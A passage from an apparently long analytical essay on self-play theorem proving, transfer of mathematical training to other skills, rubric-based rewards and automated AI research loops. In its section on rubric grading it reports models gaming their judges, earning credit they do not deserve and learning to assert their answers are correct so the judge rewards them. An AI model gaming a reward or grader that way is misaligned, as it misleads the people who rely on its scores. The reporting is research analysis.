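The larger Qwen models gained more, which suggests that the method might work better at greater scale, though three sizes from one family are weak evidence. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. That model had trained on 57,000 mathematical problems and was still better at mathematics, with an average of 41.6 against 39.1. The Llama model gained more from human-made problems than from self-made ones, 4.5 points against 3.2. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning while training on its own problems, and they call for work on safety-aware training.

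The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which self-made problems replaced the problem set. All these models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining, so the proposer had a great deal of human work to imitate when it invented programs.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, applied the same division of roles to theorem proving. Their proposer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The solver then makes 32 attempts to prove it. The proposer trains on a conjecture only if it passes three tests:

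- The solver proves it in at least 1 but no more than 8 of the 32 attempts.
- A successful proof uses the lemma.
- Its shortest proof is not too short for the length of the statement. The fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratio drop out, which removes long-winded statements with easy proofs.

Dong and Ma then reweight the remaining conjectures so that their mix of topics is closer to that of the human-written statements the solver has not yet proved. Without this step, the proposer might keep producing one kind of conjecture that reliably earns a reward.

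They compared STP with expert iteration, in which a model attempts a fixed set of statements, trains on its correct proofs and tries again. Expert iteration stalls when the remaining statements are too hard. At one point in a run with the proof assistant Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements were correct, so the solver had almost nothing to learn from. By contrast, the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's conjectures.

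STP's main run used Lean and lasted 48 rounds, in which the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. By the end, it had proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with about 13% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand, judged 13 of them unprovable, and estimated that a perfect prover would prove between 39% and 69% of the collection.

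The gains carried over to other tests. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school problems. A model that started from the same point but was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 54.9%. STP also solved 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam contest, two more than the best earlier system. AlphaProof, which trained on translated human problems and used far more computing power, later solved more than half of its Putnam set. The STP results show that self-made problems help when a solver is stuck, but not that they can replace human problems and greater computing power.

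### How fast the supply could grow

Dong and Ma want an algorithm that can improve indefinitely without new data, but 48 rounds cannot demonstrate indefinite improvement. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out conditions under which a loop like STP's would keep growing.

One approach treats mathematics as a graph in which every theorem is a point. A line joins two theorems if any prover of the relevant type is about as likely to prove one as the other. In each round, the proposer picks random neighbours of theorems the prover has trained on. Since the neighbours are about equally hard, the prover can usually prove them within a few attempts. It then trains on the new proofs, and the next round starts from those theorems.

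For this to continue, there must always be enough lines leading to new theorems. Take any finite set of theorems A. Let deg(A) be the number of lines at each theorem in A, added up over the whole set, and let |∂A| be the number of lines that lead out of A. In the simplest version, the condition is that some fixed number κ satisfies

κ × |∂A| ≥ deg(A) for every finite set A.

In other words, the share of connections that lead out of A never falls below 1/κ, however large A becomes. A tree in which every theorem has four neighbours meets this condition with κ = 2. A long chain, in which each theorem connects only to the one before and the one after, fails it because a stretch of n theorems has 2 connections leading out and a deg(A) of 2n. The share is therefore 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

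Training also has to work well enough. Suppose that after each round, the prover still does badly on a fraction ε of the theorems it has just trained on. If ε is below 1/(2κ²), Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can reliably prove after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

With κ = 2 and ε = 5%, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round, or roughly fivefold in ten rounds. With κ = 10, the guarantee holds only if ε is below 0.5%, and even perfect training guarantees only about 1% growth per round. So exponential growth could be fast or barely noticeable, depending on how well connected mathematics is. Chen and Li assume that the graph is infinite and sufficiently connected, and that the proposer can always find a theorem's neighbours. These assumptions describe an ideal system, and STP's results don't show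 whether real mathematics satisfies them.

### Which problems are worth solving

Even if the number of proved theorems grows exponentially, the theorems may not be worth proving. Chen and Li point out that a prover could add ever more complicated arithmetic problems and still satisfy their theorem. They note that Minimo, an earlier self-play system, tended to produce longer and more complicated conjectures instead of deeper ones, and that STP needed its filter for the same reason.

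The rewards explain this tendency, because the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often, and the easiest way to make a statement harder is often to make it messier. Even with its filter, STP produced some odd conjectures. One was that dividing x^n − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is true, but the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma think the conjecture might help the model connect algebra with number theory, but they concede that a human collection would be unlikely to include it.

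Szegedy had already seen this problem when he wrote that he knew of no measure of which theorems are interesting. A solve rate measures difficulty for one particular solver at one time. It does not show whether a theorem would help prove other theorems, simplify a field or matter to anyone. A proposer that optimizes only for difficulty may therefore drift into contrived problems, or keep producing variations on what the solver already knows.

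Chen and Li suggest rewarding diversity. A prover that can prove six theorems in two separate regions of the graph can easily reach many more, by reducing unfamiliar theorems to ones it can already prove, than a prover whose six theorems all lie close together. Chen and Li count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover can already prove, and design a proposer that chooses neighbours from which random walks spread out as widely as possible. This should discourage endless arithmetic, but a prover could still collect dull theorems from many fields. Their case for the new proposer is also mathematical rather than experimental.

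Another approach borrows human judgement by starting from human texts. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura et al., 2025) gave a language model 40 files from Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, and asked for theorems similar to those in each file. The model wrote 12,289 conjectures, of which 10,950 were valid Lean. Only 4,130 of these were new, and a standard automatic tactic failed to prove 3,776 of the new ones, some of which may be false. When the experiment reached its limit of 15 rounds, 25 of the 40 files were still yielding new conjectures. But the model was told to write "slight variations", and people had chosen the subjects by deciding what to put in Mathlib.

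*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a more ambitious loop, which generated conjectures, proved them and rediscovered a theorem from research mathematics. This shows that a loop can reach a result mathematicians care about, but not that it could have recognized the theorem as important. The paper leaves deeper and more insightful conjectures to future work. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) addresses the problem of recognizing importance by trying to learn what is interesting, whereas Lenat wrote the rules by hand.

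A proposer that finds a good question may still not know what to conjecture. Someone who asks for the largest possible size of a set has to guess the number before a prover can try to confirm it. *Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert et al., 2025) tested this with 457 competition and textbook problems. GPT-4.1's first attempt at a formal statement correctly included the answer 79% of the time when the model was given the answer, and 27% of the time when it had to find the answer itself. GPT-4.1 is old by late 2026 standards, and its successors would probably do much better. But guessing the answer to a given question is easier to test than choosing the question.

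There is limited evidence on how long such loops keep improving. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one for 15 generations in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*. Their agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and way of working, but cannot change the program that checks its proofs. The practice problems also get harder. Once the best agent solves more than 30% of them, the system retires some of the problems that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces them with harder ones only if the best agent has solved at least 70% of the problems at the current level.

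The share of problems the agent solved on a separate miniF2F test rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. With a fixed set of practice problems, the best agent reached only 32.0%, so adjusting the difficulty helped. An agent from the second generation had already reached 38.9%, so about four-fifths of the gain came in the first two generations, and the next thirteen added about six points. Li and colleagues also mention that Goedel-Architect, which uses a workflow designed by people, solved 99.2% of the same benchmark.

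This also tested choosing problems more than inventing them, because all the practice problems came from collections that people had assembled. Li and colleagues hope that agents will eventually propose harder problems themselves. So far, self-made problems have provided a lot of useful practice, but the most successful examples stay close to human mathematics. The second premise therefore holds for practice on known kinds of problems, but it is much less secure for a system that would have to open up new fields by itself.

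### Technical problems with a measurable payoff

In engineering, it is often easier to tell whether a solution is useful. A program that does the same job faster saves money, even if no one finds it interesting. Google DeepMind took advantage of this in AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in May 2025 that improves programs by evolutionary search.

People give AlphaEvolve a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. Gemini language models read some of the better programs found so far and suggest changes. The evaluator runs each new version, and promising ones go into a database that supplies the models' next examples. Small improvements accumulate over many rounds, and keeping the database varied makes the search less likely to get stuck on one idea. Unlike the reinforcement learning in STP or *Absolute Zero*, this process improves the programs and leaves the language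 models unchanged.

In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method known for that case had needed 49 since 1969. Google DeepMind also reported savings in its own operations:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- A faster version of an operation used in training Gemini sped up that operation by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
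- Changes to low-level code for another common operation in language models made it up to 32.5% faster.

The saving in training time is the most relevant to the research path, because a language model helped speed up the training of language models. But the saving is small. If each new model cut training time by another 1%, training time would halve after about 69 models.

Other groups have since built similar systems, such as ShinkaEvolve (2025) from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is designed to find good programs with far fewer trials. The self-rewriting agent that Li and colleagues tested is broadly similar and uses Lean as the evaluator.

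AlphaEvolve's successes depended on people in a different way from STP's. It needed no collection of practice problems, but Google's staff chose the targets and wrote the evaluators. They already knew that scheduling and training used a great deal of computing power, so even a 1% improvement was valuable. An evaluator is much harder to write when the payoff is harder to measure, as with a new theory or a new approach to training, and a search that follows a bad evaluator will optimize for the wrong thing.

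## Whether skill in mathematics becomes general skill

The research path depends most on its third premise, that skill gained from proofs and programs carries over to work that no verifier can check. Supporters of this premise often treat three different claims as one. The first is that training on mathematics itself makes a model better at other things. The second is that the methods that worked on mathematics would also work on medicine or law if someone found a way to check the answers. The third and most modest is that mathematical and general ability rise together because larger and better-trained models improve at nearly everything.

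If mathematical training itself improves other abilities, a laboratory could train a model mostly on proofs and it would also become competent at management. If only the training methods carry over, the laboratory needs a reliable way to grade work in every profession. If the abilities merely rise together, success in mathematics is a sign of general progress but not a cause of it. Bubeck hopes that self-correction will spread from proofs to other fields, which is a version of the first possibility.

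### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that did well in mathematics. They sorted their benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For each group g, they calculated the average relative gain over the model's starting point:

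ΔR_g = average of (score after − score before) / (score before).

The Transferability Index is 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math. An index of 50 means the relative gain outside mathematics was half the relative gain in mathematics, and a negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics.

For most of the models, gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. The models whose gains carried over had usually been trained with reinforcement learning. The others had mostly been trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, often from a stronger model.

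To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematical problems with each method. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its score rose from 60.4% to 85.0% with SFT on long worked solutions and to 87.8% with reinforcement learning. On a test of following instructions, its score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% with SFT but stayed at about 70% with reinforcement learning. The two trained models were almost equally good at the mathematical problems but differed by about 28 percentage points in following instructions, so a high score in mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at other work.

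Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning changing the model less than SFT does. Their measurements support this for mathematics, where the model's internal activity shifted by 8.5 units with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with SFT. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were 36.9 and 38.2, which are too close to explain such different scores.

The index also exaggerates gains from a low starting point. After reinforcement learning, the model's score on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. That result accounts for about 87% of the relative gain in other reasoning, and without it the index would drop from about 80 to about 15. The index for tasks that need little reasoning would drop from 29 to about 5 without one reading comprehension test. A later study measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench, so the very low starting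 score probably reflects how the researchers ran the test more than the model's ability to plan.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four fields at a time. Their results are open to similar doubt. The table shows the gain in percentage points on each test.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
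|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on mathematics improved every score, but it helped science less than training on logic or puzzles did. Even the gain in science is doubtful. The model's score on GPQA, the science test, rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, but guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options. The model probably learned to finish its answers and state them in the required form, which is useful but isn't scientific reasoning.

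The table also shows that performance in mathematics improved a great deal whatever the model trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already included a lot of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning helped the model use it. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters trained only on puzzles after pretraining. The share of very hard Olympiad-style problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

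Training on games can also improve general reasoning as much as training on mathematics. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 100 games, 100 mathematical problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them all on the same 3,100 reasoning problems. The base model got 56.0% right, the copy trained on programming 59.0%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%. Games' lead over mathematics is small, and further tests on harder mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive. Still, if Sudoku-like puzzles and arcade games improve general reasoning about as much as mathematics does, the case for mathematics rests on its huge supply of checkable problems rather than on a special ability to improve general reasoning.

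### Why results differ between models

The contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT has not held up well. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the weak transfer from SFT by training Qwen3-14B for one pass through about 20,000 worked solutions to maths problems. They then continued for eight passes. Scores in several other fields fell at first but later rose above their starting point. By the end, programming had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3% and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%. However, the model became more willing to help with harmful requests.

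The form of the solutions mattered more than their content. In another run, the model learned from long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose to 53.0% and its MATH500 score from 77.8% to 91.5%. When it learned from short solutions to varied mathematical problems, both scores fell. Ren and colleagues think that habits such as backtracking and checking carry over, which supports Bubeck's view of what is valuable in long proofs. But the model learned these habits from a simple game, and a weaker model given the same Countdown solutions barely improved at mathematics.

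The starting model matters for reinforcement learning as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
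|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Gemma is not an ideal comparison, because it had already learned to follow instructions and gained little in mathematics. Qwen was a base model, so it had more room to improve just by learning how to answer. Still, the results in the table contradict the idea that practice at mathematics reliably improves everything else. The results also differ from the earlier one for Qwen, whose ability to follow instructions stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

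Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which an AI system first chooses a strategy z for a problem x and then carries it out to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

Training changes how often the system picks each strategy, and the change spreads to problems that look similar to it. With one training problem x₁, the new probability of choosing strategy z on another problem x′ is proportional to

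P_old(z | x′) × [P_new(z | x₁) / P_old(z | x₁)]^c,

where c measures how much the system's internal descriptions of the two problems overlap.

Suppose that training doubles the system's probability of trying algebra on the training problem, from one-third to two-thirds, and halves its probability of using trial and error, from two-thirds to one-third. On a new problem with c = 1/2, where the two strategies started out equally likely, algebra's weight is multiplied by √2 and that of trial and error by 1/√2, so the system now picks algebra 67% of the time. That helps if the new problem needs algebra. If it needs trial and error, the system has forgotten nothing, but its chance of picking a suitable strategy has dropped from 50% to 33%.

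The Qwen model's answers fit this account. Over 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematical training. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts, though the base model might have used it given more attempts. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about transfer into mathematics. Models trained on artificial tasks kept their preference for certain strategies when they moved to mathematics, but they still needed mathematical training to execute the strategies well.

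Mathematical training would probably help most in work with a similar structure, such as programming and theoretical science, and less in work that depends on different strategies or a lot of specialized knowledge. A lawyer may benefit from checking each step of an argument, but also has to know how a particular court interprets a particular clause.

All of these experiments used small models and short training runs. The largest companies train for much longer on many kinds of problems at once, and they publish little about what each kind contributes. Broader transfer could appear at that scale, but no controlled experiment on such a model has shown it.

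### Marking work that has no single right answer

Developers might not need mathematics to transfer if they could use reinforcement learning directly in other fields. The usual approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this in medicine and science. A language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is

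r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one criterion of each type. An answer that gives the right diagnosis (the essential criterion), avoids the mistake and meets the optional criterion, but leaves out an important test, scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. GRPO can then compare answers by these scores, just as it compares right and wrong answers in mathematics.

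The best variant had the judge read the criteria and give one overall score. It raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with a judge that had no rubric. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, models trained with rubrics scored 35.9% if the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. So the method still depends partly on someone knowing a good answer.

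The size of the medical gain is uncertain because Gunjal and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score better on HealthBench even if its medical knowledge had not improved. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that test has definite answers.

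Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined this danger in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three leading models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the trained model had newly met according to its judge and calculated the weighted share that all three outside models rejected.

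With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the model was mostly learning to get credit it did not deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not keep rising.

The judges made ordinary mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, when it only implied a claim, and when it gave a related idea in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges can still award a criterion after the required information was removed from the answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to state that their answers were correct, and the judge rewarded them for it. When the judge was told to ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

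Better judging reduces these errors, but developers have to choose the judges carefully. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge. Giving confident judges more weight and discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed produced better results than any judge used alone, on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond.

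Even a perfect judge would not fix a rubric's omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the stronger judge, evaluators with the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original one. The rubrics mostly rewarded mentioning things, so the trained model's answers became more complete, but they also became less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

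A proof checker avoids this problem because a valid proof of the right statement is all a mathematician needs. No list of criteria captures everything people want from medical advice, let alone from a novel. The training methods do work outside mathematics, but the grading is less reliable, and more training can make the model worse while its reward keeps rising. These experiments also covered medicine and science, where reference answers are available, whereas in many office jobs the best evidence of a good decision is what happens months later.

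### What a general factor can show

Even if neither the training nor the marking carries over fully, a model that is excellent at mathematics may well be good at other things. Researchers can test for this with a statistical model in which one underlying ability affects every score. If model m has general ability g_m, its score on benchmark b is

s_mb = a_b + λ_b × g_m + e_mb.

Here a_b reflects how easy the benchmark is, λ_b measures how strongly it depends on general ability g, and e_mb is the part of the score specific to that model and benchmark. If g accounts for most of the differences between models, a high score in mathematics predicts high scores in other areas.

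Such a pattern can't show that training on mathematics would raise g. If one company uses ten times as much computing power as another, its model may be better at both proofs and poetry. The two abilities would then be strongly correlated even if practice at proofs did nothing for poetry. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. When Huan and colleagues did that by training a model on mathematics with SFT, its mathematics score rose by about 25 points and its score for following instructions fell by about 27, so the training had clearly not raised a single ability behind both.

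The result also depends on which models the researchers include. General-purpose language models learn from similar text with similar methods, so we would expect their scores to rise together. Including AlphaProof would weaken the pattern considerably, since it solves Olympiad problems but cannot answer a question in English.

In *GlyphBench*, Qwen3.8-27B beat the older and smaller Qwen3.5-4B on 270 of 303 games before either had trained on them, which shows how broad improvement can be without special training. If a company's next model is much better at mathematics, it will therefore probably be better at most other things too. This forecast assumes that the company keeps building its models in roughly the same way. If it starts to train them much more heavily on mathematics, their mathematical scores could rise much faster than their other scores.

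### Mathematics and other tasks in 2026

By 2026, the best AI systems were contributing to mathematical research. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents search the literature, run calculations, write proofs and review each other's work. In May 2026 it scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard set of research-level problems, setting a record that later systems have beaten. Early users reported that the system had helped them solve open problems and find new directions for research. In September, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

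Results on a broad sample of recent theorems are more modest. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2026. The systems received each theorem's statement, the necessary definitions and earlier papers that the source paper cited, but not the source paper's intermediate results. If a theorem relied on a new algorithm, the system did not receive that algorithm and had to invent one.

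OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted proof for 23.6% of the theorems in at least one of five runs, each with ten rounds of criticism and revision. In a separate comparison, the older GPT-5.5 reached 25.4% with a program that planned intermediate results and revised the plan when a step failed. Language models judged the proofs, but one of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs by hand and found them all correct. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what the best systems could do by late 2026. It does show that a model can succeed on famous problems or benchmarks with short final answers and still fail to prove most ordinary research theorems.

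In mathematical problems, unlike much other work, the model also receives everything it needs at the start. In Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, a player has to explore, gather resources and prepare for dangers that only appear later. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on this game with help from a program that kept a compact record of its plans and offered advice for each floor. The model earned an average of 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it saw pictures, and 0.3% when it read the game's original text description. More reasoning raised the score with symbols to 15.8%.

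These percentages can't be compared directly with the share of theorems proved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which could prove some new research theorems, could barely play a game once the layout of the information changed. A person who understood the game would also find some layouts harder, but could probably still play. What the model learned from mathematics did not give it a robust ability to work out an unfamiliar situation.

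The weakness may not last. In a single trial, GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% of the maximum reward with the symbol grid and the same kind of help. One trial is weak evidence, and the researchers didn't repeat it with the other layouts, but it suggests that interactive skill can improve quickly from one model to the next. The result doesn't show whether the improvement came from more mathematics, more practice at interactive tasks or a better base model.

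### Solving problems and inventing concepts

Another objection is that solving even hard mathematical problems is the wrong kind of achievement to generalize from. Chess programs surpassed every human player at a game that once seemed to require intelligence, but they could do nothing else, because the board, the pieces and the goal were fixed in advance. Similarly, whoever states a theorem for a program to prove has already chosen the concepts and decided what would count as success, and much of the most important intellectual work lies in those choices.

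Zheng and colleagues cite Georg Cantor's view that proposing a question in mathematics is worth more than solving it, and William Thurston's view that mathematics aims at human understanding rather than a stock of formal proofs. They also observe that mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve spend considerable effort working out which problem to give it. Their system starts by discussing the research question with its user and waits for the user to approve the goals. *TCSAlgBench* likewise starts after people have chosen the question and found the relevant literature.

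The comparison with chess has limits. A chess program searches among the legal moves it is given, whereas a language model working on an open problem has to decide what to define, which results to use and when to abandon an approach.

Problem solving and concept invention partly overlap. Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group while working out which polynomial equations a formula can solve, and groups became important throughout mathematics and physics. A system may likewise need to invent concepts to solve sufficiently hard problems. The *TCSAlgBench* theorems are a small example, since they require a system to devise an algorithm that isn't in the problem statement.

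The original results of 2026 therefore count against the claim that AI systems only recombine known proofs. They are weaker evidence that the systems can choose what to work on, because people had considered the Navier–Stokes problem important for decades before OpenAI's model attempted it. More convincing evidence would be a definition or question that an AI system introduced without prompting and that mathematicians then found useful in their own work.

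## Automating technology research, and AI research with it

An AI system can be useful in research long before it invents important concepts. Most of a research project is writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed, so a system that does this well saves people a lot of time. The fourth premise of the case for the research path, that AI research will become a feedback loop, is a much stronger claim.

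### Good, Drexler and Karnofsky

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design an even better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

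In Good's account, the intelligence explosion begins only after a general machine exists, so his account can't explain how automated research would produce the first AGI. The fourth premise requires systems that fall short of AGI to do enough research to produce it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described how AI research could be automated. He divided AI development into tasks such as preparing data, designing models, training them and testing the results. A separate AI service could do each task, and developers could automate one task after another until people had little left to do. AI would then improve AI without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler expected this to lead to a very wide range of services, including some that develop new ones on demand, and he saw no need for one general agent with its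 own goals. Research could then be fully automated without AGI, if no single system could do most kinds of intellectual work.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar concept in a series of essays in 2021. He called it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He partly wanted to avoid disputes about AGI, since he thought something narrower could be enough to transform the world. PASTA is compatible with the research path because it could arrive before AGI and then help to produce it, but the concept doesn't guarantee that.

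### Why AI research might be automated early

An AI system that designs drugs has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, but AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Much of it also produces a score, such as how well a model trained with a new method predicts text or how fast a new piece of code runs. Google's AlphaEvolve used such scores to shorten the training of the models it was built on.

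A commenter in the forum discussion *Sparks of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) uses these scores to connect the fourth premise to the first. The commenter considers routine AI research the nearest plausible route to self-improvement because companies can train models to do it with checkable rewards, the same method that made models good at mathematics. A model that gets better at applying this method could help train its successor in other skills.

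There are also practical reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own work early. They understand the job, and they own years of code and experimental records that a model can learn from. AI researchers are so highly paid that even an expensive substitute could be worth running. Mistakes usually do little harm, unlike in surgery, and a project succeeds even if 99 experiments fail and only one reveals a better method.

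Some parts of AI research are much easier to score than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a list of tasks from the research institute Epoch AI that divides the research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Programs can check much of the building and running, but deciding what to work on is harder to check. A team with twenty ideas and enough computing power to test one at full scale learns whether that idea worked, but not whether one of the other nineteen would have worked better.

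Progress has been fast on tasks with a clear score. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is a prerequisite for original research, but it doesn't require choosing a question or finding a method that works, because someone else has already done both.

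### When the loop would accelerate

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether automated research could speed itself up without any additional chips. The loop would go as follows:

1. AI systems search for better algorithms.
2. A better algorithm achieves the same results with less computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
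3. The larger research staff finds further improvements.
4. Those improvements let the chips run still more researchers, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle alone doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates only if the research staff grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. If software efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research effort to date doubles, this condition holds only when r is greater than 1.

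To see why, let R be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of the software, so that A = R^r in suitable units. The number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so research effort accumulates at the rate

dR/dt = c × A = c × R^r,

where c is a constant. Dividing by R gives the growth rate, c × R^(r − 1). If r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates. If r is below 1, it falls, and if r is exactly 1, it stays the same. The table shows how long each doubling of software efficiency would take if the first took 12 months.

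| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

With r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total stays below five years, however many there are. The formula then gives infinite efficiency within five years, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore also models how far software is from its limits and how large the first speed-up from automation would be.

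Eth and Davidson think, based on past data on how research effort has improved algorithms, that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also consider two practical obstacles, which are that training a new model from scratch takes months and that testing an algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They respond that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so these steps could get faster as the loop proceeds. Some improvements, such as giving a finished model better tools or a better way to divide up a task, need no new training run.

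### Research needs experiments as well as researchers

The calculation above assumes that research effort is the only input. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that a runaway loop is about as likely as not on this assumption. But they think the assumption is probably wrong, because researchers also need the results of experiments, and experiments require chips.

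How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 1 or more, enough researchers can always make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps progress. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research. For comparison, it cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, and argues that an elasticity that low would stop the loop before software became ten times as efficient.

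Economists often describe such a process with the formula

Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

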